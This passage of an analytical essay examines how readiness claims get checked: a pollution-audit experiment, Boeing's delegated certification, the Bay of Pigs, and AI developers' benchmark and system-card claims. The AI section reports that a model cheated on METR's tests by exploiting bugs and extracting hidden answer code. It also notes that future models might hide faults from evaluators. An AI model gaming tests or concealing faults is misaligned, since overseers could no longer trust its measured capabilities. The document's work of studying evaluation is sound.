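- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
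- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited this class of plant, so they were not competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

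Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked some plants that had stayed under the old rules. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Poor measurement alone does not explain the difference, because honest mistakes would not have clustered just below the limit, where they suited the client.

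Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The effect on what the regulator could learn from a clean report was larger still:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings above the limit that auditors reported as within it | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reading above the limit got a clean report | 65% | 14% |
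| Likelihood ratio of a clean report | 1.5 | 7 |

The last two rows are a rough calculation from the study's averages, assuming that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as too high. A clean report raised the probability of compliance from 56% to only 66% under the old rules, and from 62% to 92% under the new ones.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules, so better auditors or better training can't explain the change.

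Factories also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against extreme violations. It issued a closure warning or had the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% above it. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules affect the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

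The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. But an auditor who skipped the visits and measurements would have saved about 26,000 rupees per plant and lost at most 17,500 in pay, so the bonuses alone can't have made honest work worthwhile. Auditors probably also feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme. Higher pay without back-checks would probably have achieved little, because auditors could simply have kept the money.

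The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. It ran for only two years, and they warn that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude if it lasted longer.

### Checkers on the claimant's payroll

Many of the people who checked Boeing's 737 MAX airliner for certification worked for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorises employees of established manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

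The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made it more powerful during development. The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand the company's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

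A 2020 investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did checks for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

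The case for delegation is still serious. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone in government, and most of the items they check are routine. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. American airlines had also built an excellent safety record during decades of delegation. Government engineers might also have missed the fault in MCAS, since they would have depended on Boeing for information.

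These arguments are strongest for routine items and weakest for something new that could bring down an aircraft. A regulator that delegates the routine work should have more time for the rest, but it relies on the manufacturer to tell it which items are new. Similarly, a medical director could let the surgeon's own nurses confirm that the equipment is complete, but have an outsider check the emergency drill.

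Congress tightened the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and it can fine managers who interfere with these employees, though Boeing still pays the employees' salaries. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final certificates for some newly built aircraft, alternating weeks with government inspectors. This lets the agency compare what the two groups find on similar aircraft, much as a back-check would.

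### Remedies, and checks that teach people to hide

The remedy with the best evidence is to stop the claimant from choosing and paying the checker, and to back-check the results. For the surgeon's team, the hospital would pick a mentor from a list, pay a fixed fee from its own budget and have someone else time a sample of the repairs from the recordings. The evidence comes from one regulator in one state and concerns measurements that a second person can repeat. A mentor's opinion of how well a team works together is harder to back-check. Random assignment also has a drawback when the checker needs months to learn the client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments there.

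Wong and Gerras recommend that senior leaders ask for less by deciding which requirements matter, accepting reports of 85% compliance, and replacing many signatures with sampling or audits. Nobody has tested these changes together, but the arithmetic supports sampling. If a fifth of a large unit has missed a course, testing 14 soldiers chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one who missed it. The testing takes an afternoon and gives better evidence than hundreds of certificates that may all have been earned by one soldier. Senior leaders would face political difficulty, because they would have to tell the sponsor of a worthy cause that its training was no longer compulsory.

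The Challenger accident suggests that decision-makers could benefit from hearing doubts directly rather than through the chain of command. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts, including the recent problems with the seals, Thiokol's initial advice against launching and its engineers' continuing opposition. A medical director can ask the most junior member of the team for an opinion in private, before the surgeon speaks. This takes little effort, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of accidents, and nobody counts the objections that reached the top and turned out to be wrong.

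Every new check also gives people something to avoid. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the Army required a slide presentation about each contact with the enemy. According to one senior officer, soldiers stopped reporting contacts because they did not want to make the slides. A junior officer saved his old presentations and copied from them when something similar happened. Headquarters probably learned less about the fighting this way than it would have from short radio messages.

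Harsh penalties can have the same effect. In Gujarat, around 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit one. If the medical director cancels the programme after one failed practice session, the surgeon's team has a reason to practise where nobody keeps a log. The director would then see fewer failures and might conclude that the team had improved. He can avoid this by not penalising practice failures that the team records, and by reserving consequences for the final test and for anything missing from the log.

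## The Bay of Pigs landing of 1961 as a test case

On 17 April 1961 about 1,500 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's southern coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. The CIA had recruited, trained and armed them. Castro's forces defeated them in less than three days. Four days before the landing, the officer who ran the project asked a colonel what he now thought of the exiles' brigade. The colonel's reply has survived, along with many of the reports Washington already had, so his claim can be checked against the evidence of the time.

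President John F. Kennedy was the decision-maker. On 12 April, officials told him he had until noon on 14 April to stop the preliminary operations and until noon on 16 April to stop the main landing.

### The question and the reply

On 13 April the project chief, Jacob Esterline, sent an urgent cable to Jack Hawkins, a Marine colonel who headed the project's paramilitary staff and was with the brigade in Nicaragua. Esterline asked whether the last few days had changed Hawkins's evaluation of the brigade. He added that the president had ruled out any intervention by American forces. The State Department has published the cable in a set of documents that opens with Barnes (1961), *Memorandum From C. Tracy Barnes, Assistant Deputy Director (Plans) for Covert Action*.

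Hawkins answered the same day that he had become more confident that the brigade could win its first battles and also that it could overthrow Castro. He gave several kinds of evidence:

| What Hawkins reported | How he knew | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The men moved to their ships quietly and in good order | He watched them | The brigade's discipline |
| The men had fired their weapons in training more than American troops normally do | He ran the paramilitary staff | The brigade's skill with weapons |
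| After one serious defeat, Castro's troops would "melt away" | Brigade officers told him | The officers' confidence |
| The bomber squadron was equal to the best in the US Air Force | An Air Force lieutenant colonel told him | One colleague's opinion of the squadron |
| The brigade could bring about Castro's overthrow | He predicted it | Hawkins's own confidence |

The first two rows are good evidence about the brigade but almost no evidence about the last row. Well-drilled men would board their ships quietly whether Castro's army was about to collapse or to fight, so the orderly embarkation has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that Castro would fall.

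The officers' forecast is weak for a different reason. They told Hawkins that they knew their own people and that Cubans traditionally join a winner, but most of them had spent almost a year in training camps. Hawkins also spoke to them around the time of their final briefing, when officers who doubted the plan had strong reasons to keep quiet. He wrote that they were confident "without exception", but one would expect men about to go into battle together to agree on this even if the plan were bad.

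Richard Bissell, who directed the CIA's covert operations, later defended the project. Bissell's *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation* lists the evidence that few of Castro's militia would fight, including the views of brigade members who had once served in the militia. The CIA had already counted the brigade's opinion as support for its forecast, so anyone in Washington who took Hawkins's cable as further confirmation would have counted that opinion twice. According to Bissell, the cable circulated widely, including at the White House, and its readers accepted it as essentially accurate.

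### What Washington already knew

In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had evaluated an earlier plan to land the brigade near the town of Trinidad. Their staff had learned about the brigade from a single briefing. The Chiefs therefore warned that their view of its fighting ability relied on "second and third hand reports" and asked for a team of officers to evaluate the brigade independently.

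The Chiefs found no sign that anyone had tested the men against a combat-readiness checklist. None of the rifle companies had practised landing from the sea, and the CIA had not scheduled any practice. Only 18 of the 826 men in the ground force had supply duties. The Chiefs expected the landing to succeed against light opposition, but thought that supplies would fail against moderate, determined resistance. They also thought that Castro's army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless many Cubans rose up or substantial reinforcements followed.

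The Joint Chiefs nevertheless gave the plan a "fair chance" of ultimate success, without stating a number. The journalist Peter Wyden reported in *Bay of Pigs* (1979) that David Gray, the general who had briefed the Chiefs on the plan, later said his staff had in mind odds of about 30 to 70 against success. A reader could easily have taken "fair" to mean better than even, as research on verbal probabilities would predict.

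With a 30% chance of success, the landing was worth attempting only if abandoning a plan that would have worked was at least 2.3 times as harmful as launching one that failed. With a 60% chance, abandoning it needed to be only two-thirds as harmful.

The CIA agreed to the independent evaluation, and three officers inspected the camps and airfields in late February. Their report, *Annex No. 10 Evaluation of the CIA Cuban Volunteer Task Force* (1961), is in the John F. Kennedy Library among the papers of General Maxwell Taylor's official inquiry. According to the inquiry, the report was favourable overall but put the odds against surprise at about 85 to 15. It also warned that if surprise failed, a single Cuban aircraft with machine guns could sink most or all of the invasion force.

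Bissell says the landing achieved surprise. But Castro's remaining aircraft sank one supply ship, forced a transport aground and drove the other ships away, and the brigade ran out of ammunition. The inspectors had identified the plan's main weakness seven weeks in advance, though they expected the danger to arise differently.

American intelligence agencies estimated that Castro had 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militia. These totals overstate what the brigade would face at first, because the troops were spread across the island and the agencies had a low opinion of the militia's fighting ability. *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) reports that the CIA's planners knew the brigade could face as many as 13,500 regular soldiers within 12 hours, or nine for each exile, as well as several thousand militia.

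The brigade was so outnumbered that it needed help from inside Cuba to win, and the CIA's estimates of that help rose quickly. A planning paper of 11 March counted about 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. Five days later, *Anti-Castro Resistance in Cuba* (1961) gave a total of 2,500 to 3,000 active resisters and estimated that a quarter of Cubans would actively support a force that established itself on the island. By 12 April the figure was "nearly 7,000 insurgents", in small and very inadequately armed groups.

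After the defeat, Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, examined these figures in his *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961). He thought "insurgents" apparently meant potential insurgents, or simply civilians who opposed Castro. He also found no intelligence showing that Cubans in significant numbers could or would join the invaders. The March paper had predicted that Castro's forces would largely disintegrate when they met a trained opponent. Warner calls this prediction "wishful thinking disguised as analysis".

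Some evidence pointed to widespread opposition to Castro. Bissell lists about 800 fires in sugar-cane fields, a protest march by electrical workers, unrest among students and professors, and the defection of several of Castro's former ministers. In the four weeks before the landing, groups that said they had 5,000 men between them made 15 requests for weapons that the CIA did not fill. The requests suggest that some Cubans wanted to fight, but groups asking for weapons have a reason to exaggerate their numbers. Opposition to a government also doesn't show that people will risk their lives when a small force lands on a remote beach.

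### The plan that went ahead

The favourable reviews in February and early March covered a plan to land at Trinidad that the CIA then replaced. The State Department objected that a landing there would look too much like an American invasion. In mid-March the planners moved it to the Zapata peninsula, around the Bay of Pigs, which had an airfield that the brigade could plausibly claim as the base for its bombers.

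Only three roads crossed the swamp behind the beaches at the new site, so a small force could block them. But the beachhead was about 40 miles long, and the site was much farther from the mountains where a defeated brigade could have kept fighting as guerrillas. The Joint Chiefs told Taylor's inquiry that they had expected the men to take to the hills if the battle went badly. Kennedy's advisers expected the same, according to the historian Piero Gleijeses, whose work Warner summarises.

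The Joint Chiefs considered the new site only as one of several alternatives, and later said the CIA had presented the final plan to them only orally. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of one session of the inquiry, a participant said there was "no plan—only concepts" at this stage. Taylor's group concluded that the Chiefs had given others the impression of approving the new plan by going along with it. CIA officials could therefore cite the Chiefs' approval, while the Chiefs regarded the operation as the CIA's responsibility.

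The brigade had also changed, growing from 685 men on 3 February, the date of the Chiefs' evaluation, to 1,390 on 6 April. More than half of the men Hawkins described had therefore joined after that evaluation, and new recruits were still reaching the camp in the first week of April. When Hawkins said that the brigade's officers had prepared for almost a year, he was describing the most experienced part of the force.

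The air plan changed after Hawkins sent his cable. According to Bissell's memoirs, Kennedy told him on 14 April to make the first air strike "minimal", and Bissell cut it from 16 aircraft to 8. On the evening of 16 April, Kennedy cancelled the second strike, planned for dawn the next day. That decision did the most to endanger the brigade, and Kennedy made it after the noon deadline for calling off the landing, when it was too late to turn back in an orderly way.

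One piece of bad news arrived before the deadline. A separate group of 163 exiles was supposed to land in eastern Cuba on the night of 14 April as a diversion. According to a military log, it turned back because of "weak leadership" and difficulty in finding the beach. The group had been recruited hurriedly, so its failure was only modest evidence about the main brigade. Still, it was the operation's first attempted landing, and a reason to ask whether the main force had practised finding its own beaches at night.

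### Why nobody reappraised the project

Kirkpatrick's team interviewed about 125 CIA employees. He concluded that the CIA had failed to submit the project to a "cold and objective appraisal" by its best people, particularly those with no part in it. The CIA's project review committee never considered the project. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, relied for military advice on officers who were deeply involved in building up the brigade.

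The CIA project set up an intelligence unit inside the staff that was planning the invasion. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, thought the unit's members became too absorbed in the plans to judge the evidence objectively. A second group of analysts might have checked their work, but it could not see all the sources and did not know the invasion plans.

Kirkpatrick also explains why nobody called a halt. Months of haste and overwork had exhausted the staff. Hawkins was pushing the preparations forward, and nobody had enough influence to counterbalance him. The exiles were growing restless, Guatemala wanted them out of their camp, and the rainy season was about to begin. Kirkpatrick comments that these pressures prevented a reappraisal but should have shown the CIA that it needed one.

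Waiting also had worse consequences than it would for a hospital. The CIA had warned Kennedy in February that within about six months Castro would be too strong for an exile force to defeat. Kirkpatrick accepted that the brigade probably could not have stayed together and that cancelling would have embarrassed the government publicly, but he thought defeat was much worse because it brought greater embarrassment and "death and misery to hundreds". The planners therefore had to choose between landing and giving up, with little chance of a later attempt, which made a "yes" from Hawkins very convenient.

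Kirkpatrick's finding that there was no outside appraisal needs qualification. As Bissell points out, the Joint Chiefs were outsiders, three of their officers had visited the brigade, and the CIA had briefed several senior people who were not running the project. Bissell adds that Kennedy had asked the Chiefs for a review mainly to get an independent professional judgement. Kirkpatrick's criticism is strongest for the last month, when the landing site, the air plan and much of the brigade had changed and nobody outside the project evaluated the revised operation as a whole.

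Bissell concedes that the views of "men deeply involved in the operation" probably received too much weight. But he doubts that more sceptics would have helped, because they might have added to the confusion. That is a fair objection to inviting more people to a meeting, but a weaker one to having an experienced officer from outside the project spend two days with the final plan and write down what could make it fail.

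### The case for Hawkins and the brigade

Much of what Hawkins reported about the brigade proved accurate in battle. The men landed at night on a hostile shore, and at one beach they fought off repeated attacks until their ammunition ran low. Castro's forces reportedly suffered 1,800 casualties. On the second evening the brigade's commander refused an offer to evacuate his troops. The next morning, with almost no ammunition left, the men launched a counterattack.

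Bissell argues that the cancelled air strike was decisive. He estimates that Castro had 36 combat aircraft before the first strike, about half of which could fly. Afterwards Castro could launch only seven against the beachhead, and nearly all of them were at one airfield. Bissell thought it was reasonable to expect a second strike to destroy them. Without that strike, three T-33 jets did most of the damage. Ships could not unload under air attack, so the brigade lost for lack of ammunition. Nobody found out whether it could have held the beachhead or whether Cubans would have joined it.

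Barnes, a deputy of Bissell's who had worked closely on the operation, drafted this defence, so he had a large stake in its conclusion. But its central point is hard to dispute. Hawkins had said months earlier that the CIA should abandon the operation if it could not have adequate air support. On the evening of 16 April, he and Esterline warned Bissell emphatically that cancelling the second strike would bring disaster.

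Jack Pfeiffer, a CIA historian, also defended the people who ran the project. In *Bay of Pigs Volume V* (Pfeiffer, 2016), a draft that the CIA released long after he wrote it, he strongly objected to Kirkpatrick blaming them. The CIA's chief historians considered the draft unfit for publication because of its poor scholarship and polemical tone, which is a reason to check his claims but not to assume they are wrong. His argument about the air strikes matches Bissell's. According to a CIA history of the air operations, the survival of Castro's jets and Sea Fury fighters created "a no-win situation" because the brigade's bombers could not support the troops without being exposed to those planes.

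The landing was almost bound to fail without the cancelled air strike, but it might have failed even with it. Kirkpatrick asks why one cancelled strike could ruin the whole project. Bissell partly accepts this criticism, writing that the main fault probably lay in making so much depend on destroying Castro's aircraft. He also admits that even the full strikes could not have guaranteed their destruction, and that 17 Cuban aircrews might have been too few for everything the plan required.

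Taylor's group thought the beachhead could not have lasted long without substantial help from Cubans or open American support. Two of its four members, Dulles and Admiral Arleigh Burke, said there was too little evidence for that conclusion. Dulles's own agency had run the operation, but Burke headed the Navy, and the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Suppose the brigade had an 80% chance of landing successfully, then a 70% chance of destroying Castro's aircraft and a 60% chance of holding on for several weeks, and that there was then a 30% chance of enough Cubans turning against Castro. The chance of all four happening would be about 10%. These figures are invented, but if the plan needed an uprising, its chance of success could not be higher than the chance of an uprising, however good the brigade was. Hawkins's observations could justify raising the first figure and perhaps the third,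 but they were almost no help in estimating the last.

Of the three parts of the readiness claim, the brigade's ability was the best supported, though the evidence was weaker for the late recruits and for landing supplies under fire. The plan would fail if even a few enemy aircraft survived, and it gave the men no workable way to escape. The claim about circumstances, that Castro's supporters would desert him, relied mainly on hope and on the opinions of people who wanted it to be true. "The brigade was ready and the plan was not" is a reasonable summary if "ready" means ready to fight rather than to overthrow a government.

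The claim also had an unspoken condition. According to Gleijeses, CIA officials from Dulles down to the project chief assumed that Kennedy would send American troops rather than let the brigade be destroyed. Hawkins wrote that the brigade's officers did not expect such help. But on the same day José Miró Cardona, the exiles' political leader, told two of Kennedy's advisers that if things went wrong he would ask every country in the hemisphere for help, including the United States, and that this help "must come". The people who said the operation could succeed may have been describing one backed by American troops, which Kennedy had not approved.

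### A better question for Hawkins

Esterline asked whether anything had changed Hawkins's evaluation of the brigade. To answer, Hawkins had only to compare his impressions from a few exciting days with an opinion he already held. The question did not mention the landing site, Castro's aircraft or the supplies, although Hawkins knew more about these than almost anyone. Esterline told him that American forces would not intervene but did not ask what would happen if the brigade got into trouble.

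He could have asked for answers that somebody could check:

- How many of Castro's aircraft could still be able to fly on the morning of the landing before you would call it off?
- If no supply ship can unload, for how many days can the brigade fight?
- Which parts of the landing have the men practised at night, from the boats they will use?
- What have you seen this week that worried you?
- What is the chance, as a percentage, that the brigade will hold the beachhead for two weeks without American forces?

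The first question does not depend on hindsight. In February the Joint Chiefs listed no jets among Castro's aircraft but warned that the air strikes could fail if Cuba turned out to have jets, pilots to fly them and anti-aircraft missiles. By April the CIA's estimate included five T-33 jets. Hawkins had already named air support as a condition for going ahead, so he probably had a clear answer.

Esterline should have left out any question to Hawkins about whether Cubans would rise up, because Hawkins was an expert in amphibious landings and had no special knowledge of opinion in Havana. Analysts who followed Cuba but had no part in the invasion could have answered it better. In December 1960 the intelligence agencies had estimated that Castro was firmly in control and that, although resistance had risen sharply, no group of his opponents seemed strong enough to threaten him without outside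 help. A decision-maker could have asked these analysts how much difference 1,500 men on an isolated beach would make.

The answers would also have needed to be dated. After the first strike, someone could have sent Hawkins the photographs and asked him again before noon on 16 April. The plan already allowed for diverting the ships to Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico. If Kennedy had agreed in advance that the ships would turn back unless a second strike was certain to go ahead, he would have had to commit to the strike by noon or call off the landing. The planners of the later rescue mission in Iran set a similar rule when they required six working helicopters.

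Better answers might still not have reached Kennedy. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Bissell and General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, that the second strike had been cancelled, he offered to let them telephone the president. They declined, although Hawkins and Esterline had told Bissell that evening what cancelling it would mean. Rusk concluded that they did not consider the strike vital. Kirkpatrick thought a written plan stating the need for the strike, with a request for Kennedy's written confirmation, might have prevented the mistake.

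## AI developers' claims that a system is ready

The company that develops an AI model is usually the one that claims it is ready and decides whether to release it. It has run most of the tests, knows the model better than anyone else, and has a large stake in selling it. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim complains that such companies evaluate their own models and then decide alone what to release.

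"Ready" can mean at least four things here. A developer may claim that a model has reached some capability, or that it has not crossed a danger threshold, a level of capability at which the developer has promised stronger precautions. It may claim that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the model. It may also claim that the environment in which it tests the model is sealed off from the outside world. An outsider needs different access to check each claim:

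| Claim | How an outsider can check it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Set it tasks the developer has not seen, under stated conditions | An API, the connection through which customers' programs use a model |
| It has not crossed a danger threshold | Try hard to make it do the dangerous task | A version that doesn't refuse, its written reasoning, and time; for some thresholds, the company's internal data |
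| The safeguards suffice | Attack them | The exact version that will go on sale, and a chance to test it again after repairs |
| The test environment is sealed | Try to get out, and inspect the records of outgoing traffic | The developer's own computers |

In the first two rows, the developer wants a high score on the test of useful capabilities and a low score on the test of dangerous ones, so it has more reason to look for settings that bring out the model's best performance on the test of useful capabilities.

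### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two sets of scores for the model. Each set comes from a different harness, a program that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

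| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six. Picking the best makes a large difference in the left-hand column and very little in the right-hand one.

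Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. A customer who will use OpenAI's features should care more about the other column. Many people mistakenly mixed the two. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness used for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

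In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness made Sol look worse than it was, because it neither retained the model's reasoning nor condensed long conversations. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this argument, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later confirmed that such features make a big difference. ARC Prize now plans to report results with and without them, labelled as such.

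Outside testers can also explain the limits of a score. In a statement for OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that Astra had surpassed the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. In its fuller account, ARC Prize explains that this result came from the Provider Adapter harness, and that the baseline was the median number of actions among members of the public who finished each level. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world, and that it is not claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence.

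### A research intern by the developer's own measure

Claims about work inside a company are much harder to check than test scores. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern". It meant a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

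That definition specifies a task and a condition but no standard of performance. A system that finished one such task in five with constant help would meet it, as would one that finished nineteen in twenty without help.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customers' prices, and that AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures suggest that researchers find the agents useful, but they don't show how often the agents succeed. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI points out that they had more computing power too.

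The success rates are the evidence most relevant to the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are at most a day's work, but the claim is about tasks that take a few days.

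The analysis also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can raise the apparent success rate. Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 71%. If 20 of those 30 failed and 10 succeeded, the true rate would be 60%.

OpenAI volunteered most of these weaknesses, which is a reason to believe its figures. It also wrote that people still decide which ideas to pursue. But nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis, because the tasks, the records and some of the models are internal.

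The nearest outside evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each of the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

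The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested sensible ideas on small, hand-picked data and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. None of their own automated reviews recommended acceptance, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half the $3,000 unspent. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software had nearly all the same failings.

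These results hardly count against OpenAI's claim. Kirgis and colleagues did not test the newest models OpenAI had in September, and their questions were open-ended, whereas an "intern" only has to do well-defined tasks. The finding about engineering slightly supports the claim. The study is more relevant to OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because that system would have to judge for itself when a problem is solved.

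The study included only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the usual alternative, sending AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, can be more misleading because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of being accepted, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

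An outside tester could check the intern claim more directly. Researchers at several institutions could supply 50 well-defined tasks that had each taken them two or three days, and the tester could count how many the system finished with no more than one intervention. OpenAI would have to give the tester access to the system but would not have to reveal how it works.

### What outsiders tested in one system card

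Developers publish system cards, long documents that describe the tests they ran on a new model and what they concluded. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that external evaluators, including METR and a firm called Frontier Design, had tested the model beforehand. A reader could easily take this to mean that outsiders had confirmed its conclusions. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more specific:

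| Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5.5 | Support it cites there |
|---|---|
| The model is far from replacing research staff, and AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development | Internal measures, plus external testing with consistent findings |
| It has capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones | Anthropic's evaluations |
| It shows no sign of being able to develop new kinds of cyberattack | Anthropic's internal evaluations |
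| The risk of a catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) is low | Anthropic's own August risk report |

Outsiders may also have helped with the last three without the summary mentioning it, but anyone relying on the summary has outside support for only the first.

Even that support is limited. METR (2026) used five tasks and had API access to the model for ten business days. It called the evaluation preliminary and wrote that it had not tried to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment. METR did the work unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text.

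An outsider can also check the reasoning behind a safety claim without testing the model. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, would sabotage work. A reviewer can find gaps in the argument this way, but not faults in the model that the developer's tests missed.

The misalignment rating also shows how imprecise verbal ratings are. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the alignment risk from another model, Fable 5, as "very low". The Opus 5.5 card, following the August risk report, calls the overall risk of a catastrophe from misalignment "low". The less flattering word is more believable because it goes against Anthropic's interest. But without numbers, nobody can tell whether "low" means 1.5 times as much risk as "very low" or ten times as much.

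In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are now so easy for its models that the company has to rely on impressions. He also complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Claude models increasingly do the evaluations. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section for Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model can find mistakes in a report, but one that Anthropic trained may share the blind spots of the models under review, so its approval is worth much less than an outsider's.

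System cards can leave out what developers advertise elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Sol's 81-page system card does not mention this, although the claim is relevant to how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### When the outside test gives no clear answer

METR's (2026) attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows that even generous access may not settle a claim. OpenAI gave METR the final model, the model's raw written reasoning, and a version without the usual restrictions. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

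Sol often cheated, by METR's definition, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
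| Leave it out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's statement is not fully independent of OpenAI's, because both rely on some of the same OpenAI data.

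METR found the cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behaviour, and would probably notice worse behaviour. It warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had learned to hide them. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a model had fewer faults or was hiding them.

METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

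### A closer look at the same claim

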